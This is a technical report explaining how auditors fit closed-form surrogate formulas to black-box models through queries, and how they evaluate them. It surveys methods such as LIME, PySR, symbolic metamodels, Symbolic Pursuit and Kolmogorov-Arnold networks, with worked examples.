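# Closed-form surrogate models for explaining black-box systems to human auditors

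## Black-box models, surrogates and auditors

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complicated or secret one, called the black box, so that they can study the simple model instead. Hospitals, lenders, insurers and courts use black-box models to score people, and most of the people who have to judge the scores did not build the models. A surrogate can be a decision tree, a weighted sum or, the subject of this report, a short formula that combines the inputs with constants and familiar functions such as powers and logarithms.

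### Two ways to be a black box

A model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any person to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). A deep neural network with published weights is a black box of the first kind, since anyone can read the weights and still not see how the output depends on, for example, a patient's age. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because the company that owns it does not publish the calculation. The score takes in more than 130 factors, but outsiders cannot check how complicated the calculation is. Many commercial systems are both secret and complicated.

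What a surrogate can achieve depends on why the model is a black box. If the model is secret but simple, a formula might recover it exactly. A short formula for a complicated model has to leave something out because, as Rudin points out, a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself.

In both cases an auditor may still be able to use the model. Query access means that the auditor can choose any input but see only the output. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to the access anyone has when typing a question into ChatGPT. The auditor can submit the same loan applicant twice and change only the age, which a file of past decisions doesn't allow. Some systems return only a yes or no, while others return a probability, which gives the auditor more information per query.

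### Auditors and their questions

Here, an auditor is anyone who has to judge a system they did not build, including regulators, clinicians, outside researchers, and bank model validators who check their colleagues' work. Cen and Alur classify auditors by their relationship to the organisation: internal auditors work there, external auditors work under contract to it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, do neither. According to the overview in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams can see the whole system, including its training data, and regulators can see part or all of it. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users can see only inputs and outputs.

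Auditors mostly ask what a model computes, where it is wrong, and whom it treats differently. A surrogate helps most directly with the first question. To find out where the model is wrong, the auditor also needs real outcomes or knowledge of the subject.

Auditors can sometimes detect unequal treatment without a surrogate. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to audit 1,650 small classifiers. The networks used between 4 and 100 queries to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's internals did. Access to the internals was decisive in a different task, catching a developer who reports the model's response to an input other than the one queried. The classifiers in the fairness test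 had only five inputs each, so it is unclear how far the result applies to commercial systems.

Researchers disagree about whether query access is enough for an audit. Cen and Alur treat it as the minimum that every auditor should get. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to the weights and development records allows far more scrutiny. The two positions overlap, since Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. A surrogate built from queries cannot reveal them either.

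### Making a surrogate in four steps

*Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease from age and blood pressure. It calls a surrogate for such a network a "model of the model". An auditor who can query the network would proceed as follows.

The auditor first chooses the inputs, an easily overlooked choice that determines which cases the surrogate describes. The auditor can spread them evenly over every combination of age and blood pressure, which is how Alaa and van der Schaar define the problem, or take them from real patients' records. An even spread gives weight to combinations that hardly any patient has, while real records contain few examples of rare combinations. TREPAN, an early method from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations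 of Trained Networks*, instead generates artificial cases wherever the surrogate needs more detail.

Next the auditor runs each input through the black box and records the output. The surrogate is fitted to these outputs, right or wrong, so the auditor doesn't need to know which patients fell ill. This distinguishes it from an ordinary risk model, which is fitted to what happened to the patients. Moreira, Sindhgatta and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics*, note that a surrogate therefore captures the cases that the black box misclassifies as well as those it gets right. Auditors need both, because a surrogate that corrected the errors would hide them.

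The third step is to fit a simpler model to the recorded pairs. The auditor picks a family of models that people can read and usually limits the model's size. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes, each of which is one yes-or-no test.

The last step is to test the surrogate on fresh inputs. Agreement with the black box on the inputs used for fitting is weak evidence, since a flexible enough surrogate can memorize the outputs for those inputs. The general recipe given by Moreira and colleagues measures performance on the same data, which will tend to overstate how well the surrogate matches the black box. An auditor with query access can avoid this by querying the black box on new inputs.

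A surrogate can have the same average prediction error as a complex model but make its errors on different cases. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, an article on car insurance, compares a conventional regression, a more complex model built with the software XGBoost, and a surrogate regression fitted to the complex model's predictions. The surrogate's average prediction error was nearly identical to the complex model's, and the article concludes that a regression can replicate the complex model. Showing that the two models agree would require comparing their outputs policy by policy.

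Craven and Shavlik measured separately how often their extracted tree gave the correct answer and how often it agreed with the network. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree was correct in 81.8% of test cases and agreed with the network in 94.1%. On a DNA dataset, it was correct in 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7%, so it was slightly more accurate as a classifier than as a description of the network.

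In the cardiovascular example, the formula at the end of the process is

risk = a · b · (1 − b · e^(−a)),

where a is age and b is blood pressure, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Some school calculus turns up something odd in it. At any given age the risk rises with blood pressure only until b reaches e^a / 2, and then it falls. For a fairly young person, with a = 0.2, the risk is 0.061 at b = 0.61 and only 0.036 at the top of the blood-pressure scale. No doctor would expect that. The formula is only an illustration, so nothing follows about any real network, but with a real one the auditor's next move would be obvious: query the black box at those two points and see whether the oddity belongs to it or only to the surrogate.

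### Log-odds and R²

Many risk models add up their terms on a scale called log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and log-odds of −2.20. If a model adds 0.69 for smokers, the odds double to 0.22, because 0.69 is the logarithm of 2, and the risk rises to 18%. For a patient who starts at 50%, the same 0.69 raises the risk to 67%. Adding one constant to the log-odds therefore raises the probability by 8 points in one patient and 17 in another, which is why a formula for log-odds is often shorter than a formula for the probability.

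The scale also changes what counts as a large disagreement. If the black box gives a risk of 0.1% and the surrogate gives 1%, the gap is under one percentage point, but it is 2.3 on the log-odds scale, more than three times the smoking term.

R² is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. To compute it, the auditor adds up the squared gaps between surrogate and black box, divides by the sum of the squared distances of the black box's outputs from their own mean, and subtracts the result from 1. For example, suppose the black box gives four test patients log-odds of −2, −1, 0 and 1. Their mean is −0.5, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 5. If the surrogate gives −1.8, −1.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the squared gaps add up to 0.10, so R² is 1 − 0.10/5 = 0.98. A surrogate that gave every patient the mean would score 0, and a worse one would score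 below 0.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a mean R² of 0.976, on log-odds over test inputs, for surrogates that a language model wrote for 32 clinical models. Such a figure averages over patients, so it doesn't show how the error is distributed among them. In the four-patient example, three perfect matches and one miss of 0.32 would give the same 0.98, which is partly why other measures of agreement exist.

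### Descriptions, replacements and emulators

Two other things are often mistaken for surrogates of this kind. One is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly and makes the decisions itself. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which predict that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. According to Rudin, these rules are as accurate as COMPAS. They are not a surrogate for it, though, because the algorithm that found them was run on arrest data, not COMPAS scores. The rules could replace COMPAS, which is the course Rudin prefers in high-stakes decisions, but they don't explain how it works.

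An emulator is a stand-in that engineers build for speed. According to the documentation of FOQUS, an engineering software package, large simulations become intractable when coupled with optimisation and uncertainty analysis. FOQUS includes tools for making fast approximations, which the documentation also calls surrogates. One of these tools, ALAMO, produces algebraic models, so an emulator can look exactly like the formulas an auditor would want. But nobody has to read an emulator, so a neural network that ran faster and matched the simulation more closely would be the better one.

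*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) likewise separates interpretable models from surrogate fitting, and adds a category for methods that produce an explanation directly, without a surrogate. In practice, people do move models between these categories. The Society of Actuaries article suggests that an insurer might put the surrogate into production, partly because some pricing software handles ordinary regressions more easily than machine-learning models. Once the surrogate sets prices, its agreement with actual claims matters more than its agreement with the old black box.

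### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is meant to match the black box on all relevant inputs, while a local one need only match it near one chosen input. The best-known local method is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). To explain a text prediction, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a weighted sum of a few words to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. Each has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a user-set width, so a copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37 and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

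Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction by a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The explanation rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's 94% accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal this problem.

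Local surrogates for the same black box can contradict each other and all be correct. In the cardiovascular formula, near a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, an extra 0.1 of blood pressure lowers the risk by about 0.01. Near a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, it raises the risk by about 0.05. An auditor who saw only one of these explanations would misjudge how the model uses blood pressure in general. The global formula covers both cases if it is faithful to the model, but Ribeiro and colleagues considered global explanations that are both faithful and readable an unsolved problem for complex models.

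What counts as "near" a case is also a choice. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) treat LIME as one of a family of methods in which the user decides how to represent the data, how to sample around the case and which simple model to fit. They trace some of the instability in LIME's explanations of tabular data to a step that sorts numbers into bins and then draws random values from within them.

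### From extracted trees to formulas

Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from neural networks in the mid-1990s, using the networks only to answer queries. Johansson, Konig and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is In There*, extracted rules from opaque models with genetic programming, a search that combines and mutates candidate expressions. LIME turned attention to single predictions and weighted sums in 2016. Research on formula surrogates is usually traced to Alaa and van der Schaar's 2019 work, although the 2004 paper already lists symbolic regression trees among its keywords. (Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data, finding both its form and its constants.) Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues, including van der Schaar, followed in 2020 with *Learning outside the Black-Box*, which presents an algorithm that produces a global interpretation of any continuous black box.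 More recently, *SymTorch* (2026) packaged symbolic regression as a software library for neural networks. Its version of LIME fits a formula instead of a weighted sum, and it beat the original on every predictive measure tried on eight standard benchmarks.

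## What counts as a closed-form expression

A closed-form expression is a finite combination of inputs, constants and functions from an agreed list. A typical list has the four arithmetic operations, powers, exponentials and logarithms. The term has no definite meaning without such a list, because anyone can name an awkward quantity and treat it as a familiar function.

Whether a number has a closed form depends on which functions are allowed. The equation x + e^x = 0 has one real solution, about −0.567. In *What is a closed-form number?*, Chow allows only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, which with complex numbers also yield roots and the trigonometric functions. Under this definition the solution has no closed form, provided that Schanuel's conjecture, a general statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. It does have one if the Lambert W function, defined by W(x) ·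 e^(W(x)) = x, is also allowed, because the solution is −W(1). Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, call W(1) "a splendid closed form" and point out that the software packages Maple and Mathematica treat W like any other function.

Borwein and Crandall discuss seven definitions of a closed form and do not call any of them final. One, from a mathematics help site, allows rounding down to a whole number, which Chow's list does not. Informally, they describe a closed form as whatever looks "fundamental" to the person who needs it, and they expect this to vary between communities and periods.

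For surrogates the list has practical consequences, since a search can only return formulas made from the functions it has. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, gave their search five families: cubics, exponentials, sines, logarithms and one type of fraction. They tried it on a known function, e^(−3x + y), and it returned

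0.854 · exp(−2.438 · sin(1.371x − 0.0318) + 0.684y / (0.016y² + 0.204y + 0.426)).

The fit is excellent, with an average R² of 0.996 over repeated runs. Abroshan and colleagues say that the method identified the correct functional form, and it did get the outer exponential right. But the true exponent is −3x + y, while the formula's exponent contains a sine and a fraction. The method could have produced a straight line by setting two coefficients of a cubic to zero. An auditor who took the sine seriously might look for a cycle that the black box doesn't have.

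### Expression trees and complexity

One can draw any expression as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs and constants at the tips. The cardiovascular formula a · b · (1 − b · e^(−a)), where a is age and b is blood pressure, looks like this:

```
×
├── ×
│   ├── a
│   └── b
└── −
    ├── 1
    └── ×
        ├── b
        └── exp
            └── negate
                └── a
```

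The usual measure of complexity is the number of nodes in the tree. This tree has six operations, four appearances of an input and one constant, for a total of 11.

The node count depends on how one writes the formula. Dividing by e^a instead of multiplying by e^(−a) removes one node, leaving 10. Multiplying out the bracket gives a · b − a · b² · e^(−a), which has 13 nodes if the square counts as a power with its own constant. All three versions give the same risk for every patient. Partly for this reason, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, switched off a complexity penalty in their experiments, fearing it would steer the search towards a simpler but wrong function.

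The choice of list can change the count far more. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, starts from 36 items, roughly the buttons of a scientific calculator, and shows that one operation can replace them all:

eml(x, y) = e^x − ln y,

together with the constant 1. For example, e^x is eml(x, 1). Carney (2026), in *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log*, proves that the numbers one can write this way are exactly the ones Chow counts as closed-form. So the two lists have the same reach, but the formulas look nothing alike. Multiplying two inputs takes 3 symbols in ordinary notation and 17 in Odrzywołek's. Step-by-step substitution turns the 11-node cardiovascular formula into a string of 75 symbols, and the 10-node version into one of 61. A complexity of 11 or 75 therefore means little unless the list and the counting rules come with it.

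### Four nested classes

Alaa and van der Schaar sort expressions into four classes, each containing the one before:

- Polynomial expressions use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, as in 2ab − b².
- Algebraic expressions also allow division and roots.
- Closed-form expressions add exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and arbitrary powers.
- Analytic expressions cover functions that equal a power series around each point. This lets in special functions such as Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves, for example on a drumhead.

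(The nesting is a little loose. The square root is algebraic but has no power series at 0.)

A larger class of expressions can give a more informative formula even where a smaller one fits nearly as well. When Alaa and van der Schaar used e^(−3x) as the black box, the polynomial setting returned −x³ + 2.5(x² − x) + 1 (R² = 0.995), and the closed-form setting returned e^(−2.99x) (R² = 0.999). A reader can see from the exponential, but not from the cubic, that each increase of 0.1 in x cuts the output by about 26%, whatever the starting value.

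Alaa and van der Schaar suggest choosing the class of allowed expressions to suit the field, with analytic expressions for experimental physics, where Bessel functions are familiar, and perhaps only algebraic ones for medicine. Their own cardiovascular example contains an exponential, so an algebraic-only rule would exclude it.

### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to seven kinds of model. The last column is a judgement.

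| Model | Closed-form? | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, written out in full | Yes | No |
| Product of 42 factors | Yes | One factor at a time |
| Bessel function with a complex argument | Only with Bessel functions on the list | To some physicists |
| Decision tree written with indicator functions | Only with indicators or rounding on the list | Yes, if small, and more easily as a tree |
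| Integer scorecard | Yes | Yes |
| Additive model whose curves are drawn | No | Yes, curve by curve |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network (a network of adjustable curves) with named functions for its curves | Yes | Only if very small |

A neural network is a finite formula, and as Odrzywołek notes, the standard functions inside its units are elementary. Suppose a network has five inputs, ten intermediate units and one output, and every unit takes a weighted sum and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Counting the logistic function as one operation, the written-out formula has 252 nodes. Even for a network this small, a reader could not tell from the formula what happens to the output when the third input rises.

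Some methods produce unreadable formulas, either deliberately or because readability is not a priority. *SymbolNet* (2024) gives a formula of complexity 129 for recognising a handwritten 0. It takes in more than 30 pixels, through one sine and a product of two long sums. It scores a random 0 higher than a random other digit 99.3% of the time. Borwein and Crandall print an integral that fills a page with polynomials, fractions and logarithms to show the difference between an answer for people and one for a computer.

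A formula's structure matters as well as its length. Suppose a risk score multiplies 42 factors of the form 1 + w · x, where x is 1 if the patient has a certain condition and 0 otherwise. This formula has 251 nodes, one fewer than the neural network. If w is 0.3 for diabetes, a reader can see that diabetes raises the score by 30%, whatever the other 41 factors are. In the network, the effect of each input depends on all the others, a difference that the node counts don't reflect.

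The Bessel function comes from another of Alaa and van der Schaar's tests, in which the black box was itself a Bessel function, J₀(10√x). The polynomial setting failed badly, with an R² of −4.75. The closed-form setting reached 0.999 with

I₀.₀₀₀₃(10 · e^(jπ/2) · √x),

where I is a related Bessel function, 0.0003 is its order and j is the square root of −1. A specialist would recognise this as almost exactly the right answer, because I₀(jz) equals J₀(z). Most auditors would be lost. By the paper's own scheme, in which Bessel functions call for the analytic class, the result isn't even closed-form.

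Decision trees raise the opposite difficulty. An indicator function is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, and many lists leave it out. Rounding down can do the same job: the expression ⌊(age − 21)/150⌋ + 1 is 0 for anyone under 21 and 1 for everyone else. So a tree is closed-form on the help site's list. But the translation does the reader no favours. The three arrest rules that Rudin compares with COMPAS become

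1 − (1 − M · A) · (1 − B · P) · (1 − Q),

where M stands for male, A for age 18 to 20, B for age 21 to 23, P for two or three prior offences and Q for more than three. The rules were easier to follow in words.

An integer scorecard might give 2 points for being over 60, 1 for smoking and 3 for an earlier heart attack. With each answer coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the total is a very simple polynomial, 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃. If a printed table then converts points into risks, the table isn't a formula, but people can still look up a number in it.

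An additive model adds up one curve per input, and often nobody writes the curves as formulas. The software may store each curve as a long list of values and display it as a graph. A clinician can read off the graph that being 70 adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and that the curve flattens after 80. A formula for the graph's hundred steps would be harder to use than the graph itself.

So a model can have a closed form and still be unreadable, like the neural network, or be readable without one, like the tree and the drawn curves.

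### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies its own adjustable curve, and the units just add up the results:

y_j = φ_j1(x₁) + φ_j2(x₂) + … + φ_jn(x_n).

Further layers do the same to the y's. The idea comes from a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, which shows that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) explains that each curve is usually a spline (a smooth chain of polynomial pieces) plus a fixed function. Because each curve has a single input, a person can plot it.

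To turn the network into a formula, one replaces each curve with a · g(bx + c) + d, where g is a named function such as a sine or a logarithm. If the network has learned sin(x₁) + x₂², one curve should look like a sine and another like a parabola. Sovrano and colleagues found the standard procedure, which matches each curve separately, unreliable because several named functions often fit the same stretch of curve about equally well, so a small change in training can change which one is chosen. They instead put each candidate into the network, retrain briefly and keep the one with the lowest overall error. On benchmark physics formulas, this cut the median squared error across a range of training settings by up to 99.8%.

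Another choice is how closely a named function must match the curve it replaces. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) sets the threshold at an R² of 0.9. At that level, the typical gap between the curve and its replacement can be almost a third of the curve's standard deviation, and this error passes to the next layer. Bagrow and Bongard define a curve as expressible if a replacement using no more than a set number of functions from a given list matches it with an R² of at least 1 − ε², where ε is a chosen tolerance. In one of their examples, a standard network learned sin(x)/x accurately, although none of its active curves were expressible. All the active curves were expressible when they used their own method, which offers the network named functions during training.

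A formula can be hard to read even when each of its parts is simple. A network with five inputs, three intermediate units and one output has 18 curves. If each curve is replaced by a · g(bx + c) + d, the full formula's expression tree has 191 nodes before simplification. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that a network can score perfectly on their measure and still give a "cumbersome overall expression".

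### Functions the auditor knows

When Alaa and van der Schaar submitted their work to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer could not see how "combinations of Bessel functions and alike" would help most practitioners. In their reply, which NeurIPS published, they said that which functions are interpretable depends on the application, and that Bessel functions are very common in physics and materials science. The reviewer raised the score by one point but kept some of the reservation.

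The class of functions should suit the audience, as the method's developers argue, but that answer is less help to a clinician who asks for a closed form and gets I₀.₀₀₀₃. The method searches a very broad family, the Meijer G-functions. Abroshan and colleagues object that almost every setting of the family's parameters gives a function with no familiar closed form, and they would have a domain expert choose the functions for each task. This keeps unfamiliar functions out of the formula, but a familiar function can still be the wrong one, as their sine example shows.

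An auditor wants a short expression in functions they already know. For a clinician, that might mean sums, products and the occasional logarithm, while a physicist may also be comfortable with the Bessel function J₀. It seems wise to choose the allowed functions and maximum length before the search begins, because afterwards it is tempting to loosen the limits to admit whichever expression fit best.

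## How a formula is fitted to a black box

Once the auditor has chosen the allowed functions and a maximum length, a program searches for a good formula within those limits. Some programs repeatedly alter formulas at random and keep the better ones. Others start from one very flexible formula and adjust its parameters, and a few newer ones do both. An auditor who can query the black box can give any of these programs as many examples as the query budget allows.

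### Evolutionary search

PySR, the open-source program that does the searching inside SymTorch, breeds its formulas. The user supplies a table of inputs and black-box outputs, a list of functions and a size limit. The defaults in PySR's *API Reference* are the four arithmetic operations and 30 nodes. The search then goes roughly like this, following the summary in *SymTorch*:

1. PySR fills several separate populations with random formulas. The default is 31 populations of 27, or 837 formulas in all.
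2. It runs tournaments. Each one draws a few formulas from a population (15 by default) and ranks them on a mixture of error and size. The top formula wins 98% of the time. Otherwise the second gets the same chance, then the third.
3. It copies the winner and alters the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes a node of the expression tree. A crossover, which is much rarer, swaps a branch with another formula.
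4. After a round of tournaments it may simplify formulas, turning x + x + x into 3x, and adjust their constants to reduce the error.
5. Now and then, formulas migrate from one population to another.

A search that never refitted constants would discard many good forms because their initial constants were poor. Suppose the black box computes exactly the cardiovascular formula from earlier, a · b · (1 − b · e^(−a)), and the auditor has spread the queries evenly over both inputs. The best formula of the form c · a is 0.34 · a, with a mean squared error of 0.0086. A mutation then turns a into a · b. With the old constant, the new formula 0.34 · a · b has an error of 0.0116, which is worse than its parent's, so it would probably lose its next tournament. Refitting the constant gives 0.64 · a · b and reduces the error to 0.0017, an R² of 0.92.

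Throughout the search, PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each size. The formulas that no other formula beats on both size and error make up the Pareto front. With only arithmetic allowed, the front in this example begins with the constant 0.16, followed by 0.34 · a at three nodes and 0.64 · a · b at five.

Morales and Sheppard (2025) point out in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* that evolutionary searches tend to produce ever longer formulas, many of which look different but compute nearly the same thing. PySR can penalise every formula for its size, but by default it tracks how common each size has become and penalises formulas of the most common sizes, so that short formulas keep improving alongside long ones. The user can also set how much each function adds to a formula's size. SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as three nodes, which keeps the search from using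 one where a product would do. Another setting forbids nesting functions, such as a cosine inside a sine.

Because the search is random, two runs on the same data can return different formulas. PySR repeats a run exactly only if the user turns on its deterministic mode, fixes the random seed and turns off parallel processing. This slows the search, but an auditor whose findings may be challenged should probably accept the delay. Several runs with different seeds are also useful, because a term that appears in only one of them is poor evidence about the black box.

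### Choosing from the front

A front may hold a dozen formulas or more, and PySR picks one of them automatically. It gives each formula a score for how much it improves on the next simpler one:

score = −(change in ln(loss)) / (change in complexity).

The loss is whatever measure of error the search is reducing, by default the mean squared error. Here is a front with four formulas:

| Complexity | Loss | Score |
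|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | ln(1.0/0.5) / 2 = 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.1 | ln(0.5/0.1) / 2 = 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.08 | ln(0.1/0.08) / 4 = 0.06 |

The formula of size 5 has the highest score. The last four nodes reduce the loss by only a fifth, so they add little to the fit per node.

PySR's default rule also excludes any formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front. Here the limit is 0.12, so sizes 5 and 9 qualify and PySR still chooses size 5. If the loss at size 5 had been 0.13, its score would have been 0.67 against 0.12 for size 9, but its loss would have exceeded the limit and PySR would have returned the longer formula. A small change in the data can therefore change the chosen formula substantially, even when the front barely changes.

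The score doesn't account for what the auditor wants to know. If the four extra nodes at size 9 describe how the black box treats patients over 80, they may be the most important part of the formula, even if they barely improve the average fit. It's therefore sensible to read the whole front. When *SymTorch* fitted formulas to a language model's arithmetic, the textbook equations for addition and multiplication were on the front, but longer formulas with odd correction terms scored better.

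### Symbolic metamodels

Alaa and van der Schaar wanted to avoid searching over separate forms. Their method relies on the theorem behind Kolmogorov–Arnold networks:

g(x) = Σᵢ outᵢ( inᵢ₁(x₁) + inᵢ₂(x₂) + … + inᵢ_d(x_d) ).

Here d is the number of inputs, and each "in" and "out" is an unknown function of one variable. The method makes each of these functions a Meijer G-function, a member of a large family defined by an integral. Each member has four whole numbers, which fix the type of integral, and a set of adjustable parameters. Different choices of these numbers and parameters give e^(−x), ln(1 + x), powers, sines and Bessel functions.

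The parameters vary continuously, so a program can fit them by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks. The program calculates how the error changes when a parameter moves slightly, takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This works here because the slope of a G-function with respect to its parameters is approximately another G-function.

The program first draws input points uniformly at random and queries the black box at each one. It then tunes the formula's parameters by gradient descent until the error stops falling. Next, it checks whether every function in the result belongs to the class the user has allowed, such as closed-form expressions. If one does not, the program tries nearby parameter values. If none of those work, it uses a polynomial approximation of the result.

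An auditor who receives a polynomial from this method should ask why the method produced it. The black box may really be close to a polynomial, or the program may simply have found no familiar function nearby.

The version that Alaa and van der Schaar actually ran is simpler than the theorem. It drops the outer functions and adds one function for every product of two inputs:

g(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ).

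This excludes many formulas, including the cardiovascular one that the paper uses to introduce the method. Multiplied out, that formula is a · b − a · b² · e^(−a). The first term is a function of the product a · b, but no sum of functions of a, of b and of a · b can reproduce the second. The practical version could still come close, since 0.64 · a · b fits its pattern and already has an R² of 0.92. Abroshan and colleagues give a simpler example that it also cannot reproduce, the product of three inputs.

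### The four test functions

Alaa and van der Schaar tested the method on four known functions of one input between 0 and 1. They compared it with genetic programming, the breeding approach, using a software library called gplearn. The figures are R² against the true function:

| True function | Metamodel, closed-form | Metamodel, polynomial | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−3x) | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.970 |
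| x / (x + 1)² | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.981 |
| sin x | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| J₀(10√x), a Bessel function | 0.999 | −4.75 | 0.116 |

Most of the formulas in the closed-form column give roughly the right value when a number is substituted for x. At x = 0.5, e^(−3x) is 0.223, the metamodel's e^(−2.99x) is 0.224, and the formula from genetic programming, x² − 1.9x + 0.9, is 0.20. For the second function, the metamodel returned the exact formula, x / (x + 1)². Genetic programming returned 0.7x / (x² + 0.9x + 0.75), which gives 0.241 at x = 0.5 instead of 0.222. For the Bessel function, genetic programming returned −x(x − 0.773), which is 0 at x = 0, where the true value is 1.

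For the sine, the paper prints the metamodel as 1.4x^1.12, which is presumably a mistake. That formula gives 1.4 at x = 1, where the sine is 0.84, and its R² over the whole range would be slightly below zero, so the 0.999 must belong to some other formula. Even a correct power of x would only approximate a sine. Alaa and van der Schaar call the result a parsimonious approximation, since sin x is close to x on this range, and claim the right functional form only for the other three functions.

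The comparison with genetic programming is also less one-sided than it looks in the table. On the first three functions the gap is at most 0.03. All four formulas from genetic programming contain only arithmetic, and if its function list was limited to arithmetic, it could not have produced an exponential or a Bessel function, both of which were available to the metamodel from the start.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Alaa and van der Schaar's paper asked how much the result varies from run to run and whether the method still works with many inputs. Later work covers the second question in more detail.

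### Fewer terms

With ten inputs, the 2019 method needs 10 functions for the single inputs and 45 for the pairs. Crabbe and colleagues considered 55 terms far too many to interpret. They also found the method difficult to tune, because functions such as e^(−x) and ln(1 + x) need different whole numbers in the integral, and gradient descent cannot move from one set to another. Five sets cover most familiar functions, but trying every combination across 55 terms would take 5⁵⁵ separate optimisations, a 39-digit number.

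Symbolic Pursuit builds its formula one term at a time. Each term is a G-function of a weighted sum of the inputs. The method first chooses the weights and the G-function that match the black box as closely as possible. It then subtracts this term from the black box's outputs and fits a second term to what is left. After each addition it readjusts the earlier terms, and it stops when the remaining error is small enough. Because it fits only one new term at a time, it can try all five sets of whole numbers and keep the best.

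This form is ideal for some black boxes. The Cox model, a standard tool for analyzing survival times in medicine, multiplies a baseline risk by exp(b₁x₁ + … + b_dx_d), which is a single term however many inputs there are.

Crabbe and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of black box, a neural network and a support vector machine, using five public datasets and five random splits of each. In 48 of the 50 runs the surrogate had at most three terms, and in 15 it had only one. Its average R² against the black box was above 0.95 in nine of the ten combinations of black box and dataset, and 0.90 in the other.

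Some of those black boxes were not very good models, though. The network that predicted the quality of red wine accounted for only 18% of the variation in the real ratings, and so did its surrogate. A network that has learned little may be easier to summarise.

The formula is also longer than its small number of terms suggests. Every term contains a weight for every input, so a one-term surrogate for the wine network has 11 weights as well as the parameters of its G-function. In the paper's two-term example, neither function had a familiar form. Crabbe and colleagues replaced both with straight-line approximations near one wine and read off which inputs had the largest weights. This turned the global formula into a local weighted sum, which LIME produces directly. Both methods identified alcohol, sulphates and pH as important, but LIME also identified two measures of sulphur dioxide.

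Abroshan and colleagues object that Symbolic Pursuit cannot represent even the product x₁ · x₂. Strictly speaking, it can, because

x₁ · x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4,

and each square is a function of one weighted sum. (The method sets negative sums to zero, so the second square takes two terms.) But few readers would recognise a product in that, and the objection holds as a point about readability.

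### Trees of simple functions

Abroshan and colleagues replaced G-functions with the five simple families described earlier, such as cubics and exponentials. Their formulas have three layers. Each input passes through simple functions, a handful of middle nodes add up the results, and each sum passes through another simple function on the way to the output. This structure can represent products of any number of positive inputs, since x₁ · x₂ · x₃ equals exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃).

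The method generates random trees of this kind, improves the parameters of each by gradient descent, and compares their outputs with the black box's on random inputs. It keeps the best trees for the next generation and fills the remaining places with altered copies. A crossover replaces one middle node and all its connections with a middle node from another tree. A mutation changes the family of one function, for example from a logarithm to a sine, or removes a connection. The user can add a penalty for each connection to keep the trees small.

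On four functions of two inputs, Abroshan and colleagues report these average R² values:

| True function | 2019 metamodel | Symbolic Pursuit | Trees of simple functions | Genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−3x + y) | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| sin(xy) | −2.04 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| xy / (x² + y) | −5.46 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
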